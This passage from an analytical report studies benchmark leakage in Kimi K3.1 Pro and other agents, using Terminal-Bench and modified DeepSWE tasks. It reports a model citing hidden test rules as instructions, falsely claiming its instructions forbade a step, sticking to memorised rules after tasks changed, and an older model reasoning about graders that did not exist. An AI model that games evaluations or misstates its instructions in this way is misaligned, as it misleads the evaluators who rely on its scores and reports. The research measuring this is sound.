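A case from late 2026 is more informative about the stage of training, because two models with the same base behaved differently. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 post-trained with much more computation, including RL across hundreds of domains. One of its best results was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes as 66 complex tasks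 that agents carry out by typing commands, in fields from software and security to science and media. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

The tests are hidden from the agent, as in SWE-bench Verified. On November 3, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that K3.1 Pro nevertheless stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Kimi K3 never did. When they edited a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

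*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the comparison in two ways, with one attempt per task. In the first, the models solved tasks normally, and a language model checked their reasoning for hidden rules that they could not have read in the instructions or in the output of earlier commands. In the second, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list its instructions:

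| Setting | Tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the task | 63 | 9 (14.3%) | 1 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 66 | 34 (51.5%) | 6 (9.1%) |

If the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The second result is far too uneven to be due to chance.

Some of these statements could be informed guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and does not specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. But harmony textbooks routinely cover singers' ranges, so a model might match the test by supplying the conventional ones. In another task, about beta radiation from food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra calculation step and had a physical reason to take it. It skipped the step because, it wrote, the instructions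 prohibited it, although they did not. The answer it submitted fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

K3.1 Pro may also have become better at inferring what a grader would check without having seen the tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that, across 2,544 runs on biology tasks, the older Kimi K3 often reasoned about a "grader" and a reference solution, sometimes when no grader existed. More RL could have strengthened this habit. But a model that infers rules from the task should switch rules when the task states the opposite one, and K3.1 Pro kept to the old rule. That result is the best evidence that the model had memorised specific tests.

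Since the two models have the same base, the difference probably comes from later training. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) also concludes that the models differ mainly in their post-training, and notes that Moonshot has not described the training data. RL could teach a model a hidden rule without showing it the test. If the training tasks included Terminal-Bench tasks, attempts that happened to follow the rule would earn a reward, and the model would learn to follow it every time. Fine-tuning on written solutions could teach the same rule more directly.

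The leak could also have happened in a further round of next-token training. Maier reports that Moonshot removed security-related material from both the mid-training data and the RL tasks before releasing K3.1 Pro. This suggests that some mid-training took place after Kimi K3, although the launch post describes the new model only as post-trained. Because the two models share a base, a leak in the original pre-training is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but it remains unclear which later stage was responsible.

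Old versions of Terminal-Bench might help to date the leak. Its maintainers fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0, changing instructions, environments and tests. If K3.1 Pro's output includes rules found only in an older version, the model's training data probably included that version.

How many points these rules added to K3.1 Pro's score is unknown. If it passed all nine tasks only because it had learned the hidden rules, the gain was 14 points. The gain could be smaller if it failed some of those tasks or would have passed them without the rules, and larger if it used hidden rules on other tasks without stating them. Researchers could test this directly by reversing the hidden rules, stating the new ones clearly in the instructions and comparing the scores. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the model for download, so outside researchers could run this test.

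K3.1 Pro does much worse on some other coding tasks. On a 60-task test of engineering judgment in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, it scored 16.7%, compared with 45.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. This is weak evidence of inflation on Terminal-Bench, because the test focuses on choosing designs and spotting risks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored about the same, at 16.1%.

### A fall of 13 to 16 points on modified tasks

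MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, is a more systematic test of whether agents' scores carry over to new tasks. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two agents on both versions, with four attempts at each original task and two at each modified one:

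| Agent | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

With 89 tasks, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 10 points between the two versions if their scores correlate at 0.5, so both drops are probably real. The 2.5-point difference between the drops could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that K3.1 Pro depends more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek does, despite the evidence from Terminal-Bench.

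The researchers take the falls as a sign that the agents may be overfitted to the original tasks. But a modified task may also be harder, because a new requirement gives an agent another way to fail even if it has never seen the original. If an agent solved the tasks as well as before but got the new requirement wrong in 18% of cases, its score would fall by as much as DeepSeek's did. A share of 19% would produce Kimi's fall. Both results could therefore come from about the same added difficulty, without any leak, or from equal overfitting in both agents.

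Earlier results suggest that such an effect is possible. In *DyCodeEval*, even before the researchers planted a leak, the Llama models scored 10% to 24% lower on rewritten HumanEval problems than on the originals. Those models were far weaker and might have trained on some HumanEval problems earlier, but the drop was similar in size.

Faults in the modified tasks could also lower the scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. If changing the DeepSWE tasks introduced a few ambiguities or overly strict tests, these could explain part of the fall.

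What a failure shows also depends on the size of the change. Requiring lowercase filenames hardly makes a task harder, so an agent that ignores the requirement is probably following a habit, though the habit could come from ordinary programming conventions instead of the benchmark. A change to the starting code might force the agent to find a different solution. Separate results for small and large changes would show whether the agents fail mainly where the new version is harder.

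The fall of 13 to 16 points is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on over-estimation in this comparison than as a measurement of it. A suitable control would be a capable agent whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared. If that agent also lost about 18% of its score on the modified tasks, the greater difficulty of those tasks would be enough to explain the results. If it lost only 5%, most of the fall in the newer agents would need another explanation, such as leaked solutions or heavy practice on similar tasks.
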